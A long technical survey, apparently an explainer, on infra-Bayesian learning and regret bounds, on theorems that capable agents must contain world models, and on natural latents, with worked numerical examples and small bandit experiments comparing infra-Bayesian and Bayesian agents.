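Murphy may hold back at first to mislead the agent, so it isn't obvious that an agent can learn laws at all. Matolcsi gives a short proof that it can in an infra-bandit, where a fixed credal set determines each action's possible outcomes. The agent can use the same method as in an ordinary bandit, mostly playing the action with the best average reward so far. If the best action guarantees an expected reward of 0.7, its average will almost certainly stay near 0.7 or higher once the agent has tried it often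 enough. Murphy can draw the agent to a different action only by making that action's rewards at least as high, and the agent switches back as soon as they drop. Kosoy has also proved that classes of laws with finitely many hidden states are learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis, proves rates for a linear version. Each law specifies linear constraints on the probabilities of the outcomes, and Murphy can choose any distribution that satisfies them. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case. As Appel and Kosoy summarise the result, regret is at most

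Õ( Z² (1/s + 1) R √(WT) )

Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the dimension of the space in which the constraints take their values. R measures how sensitive the constraints are to errors. s describes the angle at which the constraints cut the boundary of the set of all distributions, and a shallow angle gives a worse bound. The number of actions doesn't appear in the bound. The bound grows with T at the same rate as for ordinary bandits, so within this class, protecting against everything the laws don't determine only increases the constants.

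Appel and Kosoy's framework of 2025 is far more general. Murphy can react to the whole history, and a single "action" can be a policy for an entire episode, so the framework includes reinforcement learning with periodic resets. They measure difficulty with a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, the trade-off between regret and information that Foster's group introduced. A law now counts as close to the agent's current estimate if the estimated distributions nearly fit inside the law's credal sets. If dec(ε) is the coefficient when estimates are accurate to within about ε per step, then

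regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T)

Here β limits the total error of the estimates, α limits how much they overstate the reward, and δ is the small probability that these limits fail. For N laws, β is ln(2N/δ), close to what Bayesian updating gives in the ordinary case. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.001, a million steps and a coefficient equal to ε, the regret is at most about 15,000.

The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each law has a bettor who makes money if the law is true and the market's forecasts stray outside it. An extra, pessimistic bettor makes money when the market's reward forecasts are too high. The market sets its forecasts to keep total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning and neither kind of error can last long. The pessimist is necessary because a forecast can fit a true law and still be too high. For example, a constant forecast of 0.9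 fits the law that a lever pays at least 0.7, even if the lever really pays 0.8.

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, but it doesn't match the upper bound. For instance, if the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2). Together, the bounds still determine when regret can grow like T raised to a power below 1, provided the agent can estimate well enough.

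For linear bandits, the new theory reduces Z² to Z, a tenfold improvement when Z = 10. For reinforcement learning in episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and T episodes, regret is at most Õ(H√(S³AT)). An earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). If both bounds use the same scale for rewards and we ignore constants and logarithms, the new one is lower once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes with 10 states and 5 actions.

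The regret in these theorems is relative to the maximin value, which is often a lower benchmark than the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose the maximin value partly because, for some problems in this setting, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could match its dependence on T.

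Kosoy and Pathak gave a partial answer in October 2026. For linear laws, when the arms and the outcomes each form a Euclidean ball, they found a polynomial-time algorithm with regret Õ(√T), the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that represents what it has learned about the average outcomes of each arm. It plays the arm with the best worst case, with a penalty for outcomes far outside the ellipsoid. When the observed average strays too far, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again, which can happen only about log T times. An earlier version with blocks of fixed length had regret of T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the improvement from their notes.

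Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This is a serious restriction, because the probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes form a simplex. In most of the hard cases, finding the best arm is infeasible even when the law is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy but learning is hard.

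Research has begun to move beyond bandits. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) covers prediction with hypotheses that allow several labels, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports on agents in simulation.

### How much do the guarantees cover?

Matolcsi judged the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents to be "pretty weak", and the policy that fails on 0, 1, 0, 1 shows why. The original form of infra-Bayesianism does exclude this policy. Under a law that allows any observations, Murphy would produce the pattern and make the agent lose 1 per turn, so the policy has high regret.

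But suppose the agent also loses 3 whenever it observes a 1. Murphy could then show a 1 on every turn, and the agent would lose 3 per turn. With the alternating pattern, the agent would lose on average only 1.5 per turn from the observations and 1 from playing B. If Murphy had enough control to produce the pattern, it would choose something worse for the agent, and if it had less control, it couldn't keep the pattern going for long. The policy therefore has low regret under every infra-bandit law, but the agent can still fail for ever in an environment that happens to alternate.

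More detailed laws help, even if they are incomplete. Suppose we add a law under which every position divisible by 4 or 9 has a 0 and Murphy controls the rest, and consider the policy that fails on the square-free sequence. Murphy can now show a 1 on at most 2/3 of turns, for an average loss of 2 per turn. The square-free sequence has a 1 on about 61 per cent of turns, for an average loss of 1.82, and playing B adds 1, for a total of 2.82. Murphy would now choose the sequence, so the policy has high regret under this law. No finite-state law describes the sequence exactly, but a close approximation is enough.

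An infra-Bayesian agent can go wrong when things turn out better than its laws can explain. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and believes that an evil deity controls everything else. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. None of its laws allow such good luck, so it has no plan for the situation and no reason not to touch the stove.

One proposed remedy is to add laws such as "the stove always burns, and everything else costs me at most 0.2 per turn on average". Matolcsi doubts that this works, because the law has to specify the averaging period. If the period is fixed, the environment can alternate between ever longer runs of good and bad luck until it contradicts every such law. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, the class may stop being learnable. One law could then be that the stove burns the agent for half its life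 and afterwards turns things to gold, and the agent could test this only by spending half its life getting burned. The false promises in Morse code also remain a problem for infra-Bayes-optimal agents with a badly chosen prior.

Appel and Kosoy's framework gives part of an answer. Several laws can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable true law guarantees. In the earlier example, if the class also contains the law "the right lever pays at least 95 per cent of the time", an agent facing a right lever that always pays has to earn about 0.95 per step in the long run, rather than 0.7. The agent assumes the worst only about what none of its laws describe. Adding laws also takes little extra data, because β grows with the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand laws to a million raises it from 14.5 to 21.4 when δ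 = 0.001. But the market has to keep a bettor for every law, so the computation grows much faster than the regret bound.

Pessimism is also accurate in some settings, such as zero-sum games, where the other player really is an adversary. Kosoy considers it trivial that infra-Bayesian agents do as well in these games as the game allows. For games in general, she conjectured in 2021 that they would learn to play only rationalizable strategies, which are those that make sense against an opponent who also plays sensibly. Matolcsi thinks the framework improves on classical theory, which gives no guarantee when the truth is outside the hypothesis class. But he has no clear idea how detailed the laws would have to be before an agent could rely on them in the real world.

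## Can theorems about what agents must represent be carried from one framing to the other?

The results so far bound how much reward an agent loses. Another group of theorems shows what an agent that loses little must know about its environment. If every capable agent contains an accurate model of its world, engineers might be able to extract that model and use it to check the agent's plans. The first theorems in this group assume good performance on every task in a large class. A newer one assumes only good performance on average, so we can compare what follows from each assumption.

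### Good performance on every task

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision in a world of variables that affect each other, such as weather, traffic and journey times. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. A mixture of interventions is a random choice among them with known probabilities. The agent knows which mixture applies, and its regret is at most δ under every mixture.

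Richens and Everitt use the agent's policies under all these shifts to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its reward. The model has a graph of which variables directly influence which, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It is exact if the agent is optimal. Otherwise it may leave out weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.

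The method looks for mixtures of interventions at which the agent changes its decision. In a simplified, invented example, action 1 beats action 0 by an unknown amount Δ under one intervention. A second intervention fixes every variable, so we can calculate from the reward function that action 0 is better by 1. If the first intervention applies with probability m and the second applies the rest of the time, action 1 is better overall when mΔ is more than 1 − m. If an optimal agent switches at m = 0.25, Δ must be 3. For the same Δ, an agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere from 0.225 to 0.275, so our estimate of Δ could be anywhere from 2.64 to 3.44. With a regret of up to 0.01, the estimate would be between 2.96 and 3.04.

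The theorem covers only decisions that don't change the variables the reward depends on, so it excludes most reinforcement learning. It also has rare exceptions. For instance, if a variable affects the spread of the reward but not its average, changing that variable never alters the best decision, so the policy contains no information about it.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents that act over many steps. The environment now stays fixed and the goals vary. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent can't randomise, sees the full state, and can get from any state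 to any other.

The policy then determines every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P can be estimated accurately even from an agent with a poor success rate, if its goals are deep. With P = 0.2, n = 1,001 and δ = 0.9, the error in the estimate is at most 0.057, even though the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as it could. But if goals concern only the next step, even an optimal policy reveals nothing about P. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become good at a wide range of long tasks without learning a model of its environment. They don't claim that the agent uses this model to plan.

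In the terms used so far, each goal gives the same environment a different reward, and the assumption bounds worst-case regret over all the resulting environments. The agent knows which goal it has, so it has already finished learning.

Richens and colleagues also give a version about belief. Suppose the agent comes within a factor of 1 − δ of the best success rate according to its own model, whether or not that model is right. The same algorithm then recovers the model with the same error bound, but the result no longer shows what the world is like. For example, if an agent wrongly believes a door opens 90 per cent of the time and acts accordingly, the algorithm recovers a probability near 0.9. The result is similar to Savage's theorem, which derives beliefs from consistent choices, but it allows for imperfect planning.

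### Turning a prediction into a bet

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only low average regret over a set of goals and lets the agent randomise. For each goal, the agent has to take a particular action in a particular state n times. Before it starts, it bets on whether a certain next state will follow at most k times or more than k times. It achieves the goal if it completes the attempts and wins the bet. There is one goal for every transition and every k from 0 to n.

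Let u₁ and u₂ be the chances of winning with each bet, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse one. Its chance of success is then the larger of u₁ and u₂ minus w|u₁ − u₂|. Nayebi normalises regret by dividing the shortfall by the best possible chance of success, which gives

normalised regret = w × |u₁ − u₂| / max(u₁, u₂)

If the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, regret is 0.75 times the probability of the wrong action. An agent that picks the wrong bet one time in ten succeeds with probability 0.74 instead of 0.8, so its regret is 0.075. Conversely, a regret of 0.03 means that it picks the wrong bet 4 per cent of the time. (An agent that also bungles the attempts has a higher regret, so the formula still gives an upper limit on w.)

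We can infer much less from an agent's regret when bets are close to even. If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always picks the worse bet has a regret of only 0.039.

The agent's bets reveal the transition probability because the better bet changes as k rises. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and the agent makes n = 100 attempts. "More than k" is the better bet for k from 0 to 29, and "at most k" is better from 30 onwards. An optimal agent therefore picks "more than k" 30 times. Nayebi's estimate is this count minus ½, all divided by n, which gives 0.295. For an agent that randomises, the count is the sum of its probabilities of picking "more than k".

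The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. Near the switching point the bets are almost even, so the agent can choose badly at little cost. The number of such bets grows only like √n, so they matter less as n rises. Elsewhere, wrong choices are expensive, and the limit on regret keeps them rare. If r is the average regret over all the goals, the average error over all the transitions is at most

t/√n + r/c + a term of order 1/n

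Here c is the lowest ratio of regret to wrong-action probability among clear bets, and t rises as the standard for a clear bet gets stricter. If bets at 0.8 to 0.2 or better count as clear, c is 0.75 and t is 2. With n = 10,000 and r = 0.05, the bound without its last term is about 0.087.

A limit on regret constrains an agent less if the agent can randomise. A deterministic agent that picks the wrong side of a 0.8 to 0.2 bet has a regret of 0.75, so any limit below 0.75 rules out that choice. An agent that randomises could toss a coin before every bet and pick the wrong side only half the time. Its regret on these bets would never exceed 0.5, yet its choices would reveal nothing. This is partly why a failure rate of 0.9 can be good enough for Richens and colleagues' theorem but not for Nayebi's.

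Even with a perfect transition model, an agent can't answer every question about causes. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether a light comes on, and pressing a button either does nothing or reverses the result. With either kind of button, the light comes on half the time, whether or not the agent presses it. If the light comes on when the agent hasn't pressed the button, the agent can't tell from its model whether pressing it would have kept the light off.

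### Total failure on fifty goals

An agent with an average regret of 0.05 over 1,000 goals could perform perfectly on 950 of them and fail completely on the other 50. Suppose an environment has two states and five actions, and so 20 transition probabilities. With 49 attempts per goal, k can take 50 values for each transition, which makes 1,000 goals. The 50 failures could then all concern the same transition.

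If that transition never happens and the agent always bets wrong on it, the estimate is about 1 instead of 0. The other 19 estimates are within about 0.03 of the truth, so the model is accurate on average. But anyone using it to check a plan that depends on the twentieth transition would get the wrong answer.

If the agent fails on every goal for one transition in 20, the average error stays at 0.05 or more, however many attempts (n) each goal involves. Under Richens and colleagues' assumption, the agent can't fail completely at any goal, so the error for every transition goes to zero as n grows.

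| Theorem | Requirement on the agent | What the policy reveals | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Regret at most δ under every mixture of local interventions | Causal graph and its probabilities | Proportional to δ, when δ is small, for each probability |
| Richens and colleagues | At least 1 − δ times the best success rate on every goal up to depth n | Transition probabilities | Falls like 1/√n for each transition, for any δ below 1 |
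| Nayebi | Average regret at most r over the bets | Transition probabilities | Only the average is bounded, and it may stay near r for any n |

Dividing a bound on average regret by a goal's weight gives a bound for that goal, just as dividing a bound on Bayesian regret by an environment's prior probability gives a bound for that environment. With N equally weighted goals, the regret on any one of them is at most N times the average. For 1,000 goals and an average of 0.05, this gives a bound of 50, which is useless because normalised regret never exceeds 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 on every goal, the average would have to be 0.0001 or less.

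We can bound the error for each transition by limiting the average regret over that transition's 50 goals, without a bound for each goal. This average is at most 20 times the overall average. Nayebi uses the same division for blocks of related tests, where a block with a tenth of the total weight has at most ten times the average regret. The overall average also limits the regret on most goals without any such factor. If it is 0.05, at most a tenth of the goals can have a regret of 0.5 or more.

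The factors become large even in small environments. Richens and colleagues ran experiments in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts per goal, Nayebi's set would contain 102,000 goals, and the average regret would have to be below one in a million to guarantee regret of at most 0.1 on each goal.

In those experiments, the agents learned from random sequences of actions. Each failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so the 2025 theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the extraction algorithm still recovered models with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This supports the idea that average competence is enough for a model that is accurate on average. The reported errors are averages, so a few transitions could still have large errors.

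Nayebi averages regret over goals in one environment, whereas Bayesian regret is averaged over environments. The following argument connecting the two is the present author's inference. The agent bets on its first move, so if it has no earlier experience, it must bet the same way in every environment. Suppose a transition has probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.8 in another, and the bet is whether it will happen more than 50 times in 100. Whichever side the agent picks, it is almost certain to lose in one of the two environments, so under an even prior its Bayesian regret is about ½. The agent can therefore achieve low Bayesian regret on these bets only after a period of learning. After that period, dividing its Bayesian regret by the prior weight of the true environment gives an upper bound on r in that environment. With a weight of 0.01, a Bayesian regret of 0.0005 implies an r of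 at most 0.05, and Nayebi's theorem then applies.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

Richens and colleagues left open what agents must know when they can't observe the full state. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), Santiago Cifuentes extended their theorem to such agents and to agents that randomise. Nayebi notes that the goals in that paper are still fully observed, and instead uses bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions.

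An even-odds bet reveals only which side the agent thinks more likely. It makes the same choice whether the probability of an observation is 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proves that even perfect play on all such bets may leave the probabilities undetermined. The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the observation and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. An optimal agent switches to the lottery once its chance exceeds the probability of the observation. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of r, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

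2r + 1/(4K²)

For K = 10 and r = 0.005 this is 0.0125, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.11. Decision theorists have long used such lotteries to measure people's subjective probabilities. Here the lotteries recover the true probabilities, because regret is measured relative to what really happens.

Low average regret also requires memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but one favors a bet by 0.8 to 0.2 and the other favors the opposite bet by the same margin. An agent that doesn't remember which history it is in bets the same way in both, so its regret averages 0.375 over the two. If such cases make up a tenth of the evaluation, its overall average regret is at least 0.0375, and any agent that does better must remember the difference in at least some of them. If they make up one case in 10,000, forgetting the difference adds less than 0.00004 to the average.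 An agent can therefore have very low average regret without remembering a distinction that rarely matters, even if a mistake about it would be disastrous.

Nayebi also concludes that if the regret of two agents vanishes on the same set of tests, and neither agent's memory keeps any distinction that the clear bets don't require, then the contents of the two memories differ only in their labels.

### Natural latents

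In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) start from the Bayesian side and reach a similar conclusion about translation. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same observations. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network. Alice wants to know whether something inside Bob's network must correspond to her idea of the die's bias.

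Split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the first 100 rolls and the next 100. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is approximately natural for two well-separated regions. Measuring either region gives almost the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the positions of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

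Wentworth and Lorell measure departures from both conditions in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one of X₁ and X₂. Both errors are zero when the conditions hold exactly.

Their main theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. The proof is short in the exact case. Suppose Bob's latent mediates, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given it, and Alice's is redundant, so it is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Given Bob's latent, these two functions are independent. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value once we know Bob's.

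In the approximate case, the uncertainty left about Alice's latent is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and records which side came up more often in the first batch. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch nearly always has the same majority side as the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, which is the redundancy error. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the first batch's majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

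If Alice's latent is natural, she can therefore be sure that Bob's latent contains it, whatever his model, as long as his latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. No weaker condition would be enough. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. For his latent to contain Alice's in both cases, he must be able to work hers out from either variable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

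All this assumes that Alice and Bob give exactly the same probability to every possible observation. No step of the proof involves a prior, a reward or regret, so the theorem is Bayesian mostly because of this assumption.

### Replacing shared predictions with low regret

Low regret under log loss gives an approximate version of the assumption. If a Bayesian gives the truth some prior weight, the mixture bound implies that their excess loss per observation shrinks towards zero. If this holds for both Alice and Bob, their predictions are usually close to the truth and so to each other. We can then ask which steps of the theorem still hold when the predictions are close but not identical.

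*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a reason to doubt that such theorems carry over. In its example, a channel carries a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^(−50). About 50 bits of evidence would therefore be enough to turn one agent's predictions into the other's. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty. Each latent meets the naturality conditions almost perfectly within its agent's own model.

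A variant constructed by the present author indicates that low regret doesn't exclude such cases, even though a difference of 50 bits per observation is large for log-loss regret. Suppose the two parts of each observation are usually unrelated, but one time in 1,000 the second part copies a million-bit message from the first, and a flag in both parts marks when this happens. Alice knows all this. Her latent, which consists of the flag and any copied message, is exactly natural and contains about 1,000 bits on average. Bob is right about everything except the rate of copying, which he thinks is 2^(−50).

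Bob's regret is only about 0.04 bits per observation. In his model an empty latent is natural to within a billionth of a bit, but it contains no information about Alice's 1,000 bits. The error in naturality is an average under Bob's model, so it gives almost no weight to an event he considers nearly impossible. If Bob were a Bayesian who gave the true rate a prior weight of 2^(−20), the mixture bound would limit his total regret to 20 bits, so he could keep losing 0.04 bits per observation for only about 500 observations.

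The theorem still holds when each agent's model satisfies the conditions exactly. This too is my own inference, though it relies on a lemma that Wentworth and Lorell prove. Suppose Bob's expected regret is at most ε bits per observation.

1. Take real observations and compute Bob's latent from each one as his model would. Adding the latent in this way doesn't change the divergence, so the real distribution of observations and latents together is still within ε bits of Bob's model.
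2. By the lemma, if a variable mediates exactly under one distribution, and a second distribution is within ε bits of the first, the variable mediates to within ε bits under the second. Bob's latent therefore mediates to within ε bits on real data.
3. Alice is certain that her latent has the same value whether she computes it from X₁ or from X₂. If the two values ever differed in reality, her log loss would be infinite. As long as her regret is finite, her latent is redundant on real data too.
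4. The main theorem now applies to the real data, so Bob's latent determines Alice's to within ε bits.

Exactness is a strong requirement, since Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate. For these, an error that is negligible in the agent's model can be large in reality, up to roughly the difference in probabilities multiplied by the size of the observations in bits. In the variant, this is 0.001 times a million, or 1,000 bits. So if both agents' predictions converge to the truth, translation eventually becomes possible, but it may take much longer when the observations are large. If the truth is outside their hypothesis classes, each agent may settle on a different approximation, and even low regret relative to its own best hypothesis doesn't make their predictions agree.

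Several partial repairs exist for approximate latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proposes a standard way to construct a latent, by redrawing each part of the observation at random given the others. In the million-bit example, the two agents' latents still differ greatly, but their implications for the observations differ by only about 100 bits. A later addition to the post proves a general bound that weakens as the number of variables grows. One commenter wondered whether the original behaviour needed fixing, because a single clever experiment can rightly change which concepts scientists use.

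Another repair resembles moving from an average to a worst case. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, if a latent is approximately natural for a weighted average of several distributions, and remains so when the weights change, then it is approximately natural for each distribution. A single prior, meaning one choice of weights, isn't enough because a distribution with a tiny weight hardly affects the average. Varying the weights reveals when a latent works only for the heavily weighted distributions.

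The third repair gives up probabilities, and *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* instead defines mediation and redundancy in terms of the shortest programs that reproduce particular data. According to a reply in a discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, this version doesn't have the problem with tiny mixtures, and any divergence between the agents' priors, measured in bits, is added to the error. If translating between the agents' programming languages takes a 100-bit program, the error would rise by about 100 bits. As with log-loss prediction, a different prior then adds a fixed number of bits, but no computer can calculate the shortest programs in general.

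## Do agents built on the two criteria behave differently?

The theorems so far bound what policies can achieve, but they don't show whether programs built on the two criteria would act differently in practice. The experiments that test this are still small. They use two-armed bandits, random environments with a few states, and 13-by-13 mazes.

### Training against the worst prior

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their theory of least favourable priors on five randomly generated sets of 16 environments. For each set, they calculated the minimax policy and the Bayes-optimal policy for a uniform prior. The minimax policy had significantly lower worst-case regret.

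By definition, no policy could have had lower worst-case regret than the minimax-regret policy, so the comparison mainly shows how poor a substitute the uniform prior is. With 16 environments, a uniform prior gives only a sixteenth of the weight to the environment that the resulting policy handles worst. Designers who know nothing about the environment often choose this prior because it seems neutral.

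A harder test allowed infinitely many environments, each with five states and two actions, and lasted 1,000 steps. Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so Kleine Buening and colleagues alternated between small improvements to the policy and small changes to the prior that made it worse for the policy. They compared three policies: the approximate minimax policy, the best response to a uniform prior, and the best response to the worst prior they had found. They scored each on six priors, including one that allowed only environments without randomness and one that put all its probability on a standard test problem called Chain.

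The approximate minimax policy was the most robust across the six, although the method doesn't guarantee this when the search is approximate. It also did better overall than the best response to the least favourable prior. This fits the earlier result that a policy can be Bayes-optimal under that prior and still have high worst-case regret.

### A better lever that may be dangerous

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, by Manish Aryal and colleagues, describes what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent. They first gave it a single probability distribution, so its worst-case rule had no effect. In four ordinary bandits, its regret and choices exactly matched a Bayesian agent's, so any differences in the other bandit tests should come from the worst-case rule and the priors.

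In one of those tests, one lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying lever also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. (This is not a trap in the sense used earlier, because the agent can carry on afterwards.)

The reported regrets imply runs of 100 steps and a 1 per cent chance of the big loss. In a risky world, the better-paying lever is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull on average, so each pull of it adds 9.6 to the regret. In a safe world, each pull of the other lever adds 0.4.

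All the agents start with an even prior over which lever gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both kinds of world possible without giving either a probability, and values each action by how well it does in whichever kind of world is worse for that action.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a big loss | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
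|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
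| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward at that step. In mostly risky worlds, the greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. Both had a median regret of 9.6, which corresponds to a single pull of the dangerous lever.

With a prior of 1 per cent, the greedy Bayesian agent pulled the dangerous lever about 63 times in a typical run. It stops only when it loses 1,000, which proves that the world is risky because such a loss can't happen in a safe one. The chance of at least one such loss in 100 pulls is 63 per cent, close to the 65 per cent in the table.

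This happens only if the prior is very wrong. Suppose the agent has learned which lever pays more and thinks the world is risky with probability q. It expects 0.7 − 10q from that lever and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the better-paying lever whenever q is above 0.04. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1 and 99 per cent. A Bayesian agent that started with a prior of 50 per cent, or even 10 per cent, would therefore have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

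In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, which means that it pulled the worse lever 99 times out of 100. That lever behaves the same way in both kinds of world, so pulling it gave the agent no evidence about whether the other lever was dangerous. Kosoy called this pattern Bayesian paranoia, though here a worst-case rule produced it instead of a prior.

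An agent that minimised worst-case regret would be almost as cautious. If we ignore the regret incurred while finding out which lever pays more, its best policy is to avoid the better-paying lever altogether with probability 0.94, and otherwise to pull it until the first big loss. Its expected regret is then about 37.5 in both safe and risky worlds, compared with 40 in a safe world for an agent that always avoids the lever. Under the corresponding least favourable prior, the probability of a risky world is about 6 per cent.

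The true world was in every agent's hypothesis class, so this experiment tests the effect of a bad prior. It doesn't test the case infra-Bayesianism was designed for, where none of the agent's hypotheses is true.

### Guaranteed reward or low regret?

Maximising guaranteed reward and minimising worst-case regret lead to similar behaviour in the trap bandit, but to different behaviour in a second bandit that Aryal and colleagues tested. In the second bandit, lever 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses both probabilities again at each step, so past results may not help predict the next one.

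The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2, because lever 2 guarantees a reward of 0.4 per step and lever 1 guarantees 0.3. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. An agent certain that lever 1 yields 0.7 and lever 2 yields 0.4 always pulls lever 1, and its regret can reach 0.5 per step, compared with at most 0.3 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

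This is a weak test of Bayesian agents, because few people would choose such a prior. Aryal and colleagues grant that a uniform prior over the allowed combinations also favours lever 2. Under that prior, lever 2 has an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for lever 1, so this Bayesian agent acts exactly like the infra-Bayesian one. But they argue that the intervals alone don't determine a prior, so the Bayesian's choice depends on an extra assumption.

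Nor does the infra-Bayesian agent minimise worst-case regret. Suppose an agent pulls lever 1 with probability x. Its expected regret is highest in one of two cases:

- If lever 1 pays 0.7 and lever 2 pays 0.4, the regret per step is 0.3(1 − x).
- If lever 1 pays 0.3 and lever 2 pays 0.8, it is 0.5x.

The two are equal at x = 3/8, where both are 0.1875.

| Policy | Guaranteed reward per step | Largest expected regret per step |
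|---|---|---|
| Always lever 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Always lever 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Lever 1 with probability 3/8, otherwise lever 2 | 0.3625 | 0.1875 |

Over 1,000 steps, the mixture lowers the largest expected regret from 300 to 187.5, but it also lowers the guaranteed reward from 400 to 362.5. Which policy is better depends on whether the designer cares more about guaranteed reward or about regret.

The mixture helps only if the mechanism can't base the probabilities on which lever the agent has picked. If it can, the agent's regret is 0.5 when it picks lever 1 and 0.3 when it picks lever 2, so always pulling lever 2 is best on both measures. Aryal and colleagues mention a mechanism that responds to the agent's pick in this way when they defend their agent's refusal to switch to lever 1 after a run of good results.

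With other intervals, the two criteria can favour different levers. If lever 1 paid between 0.3 and 0.4 and lever 2 between 0.29 and 1, the infra-Bayesian agent would always pull lever 1 because it guarantees 0.01 more reward. Its regret could reach 0.7 per step, compared with at most 0.11 for always pulling lever 2.

Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α. The agent took only the closed box when α was above 0.55, which is when that choice earns more on average. But the agent already knew α and all the payoffs, so there was no uncertainty to which a worst-case rule could apply. A Bayesian agent with the same model of how predictions depend on its policy would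 have made the same choice.

### The cheese and the corner

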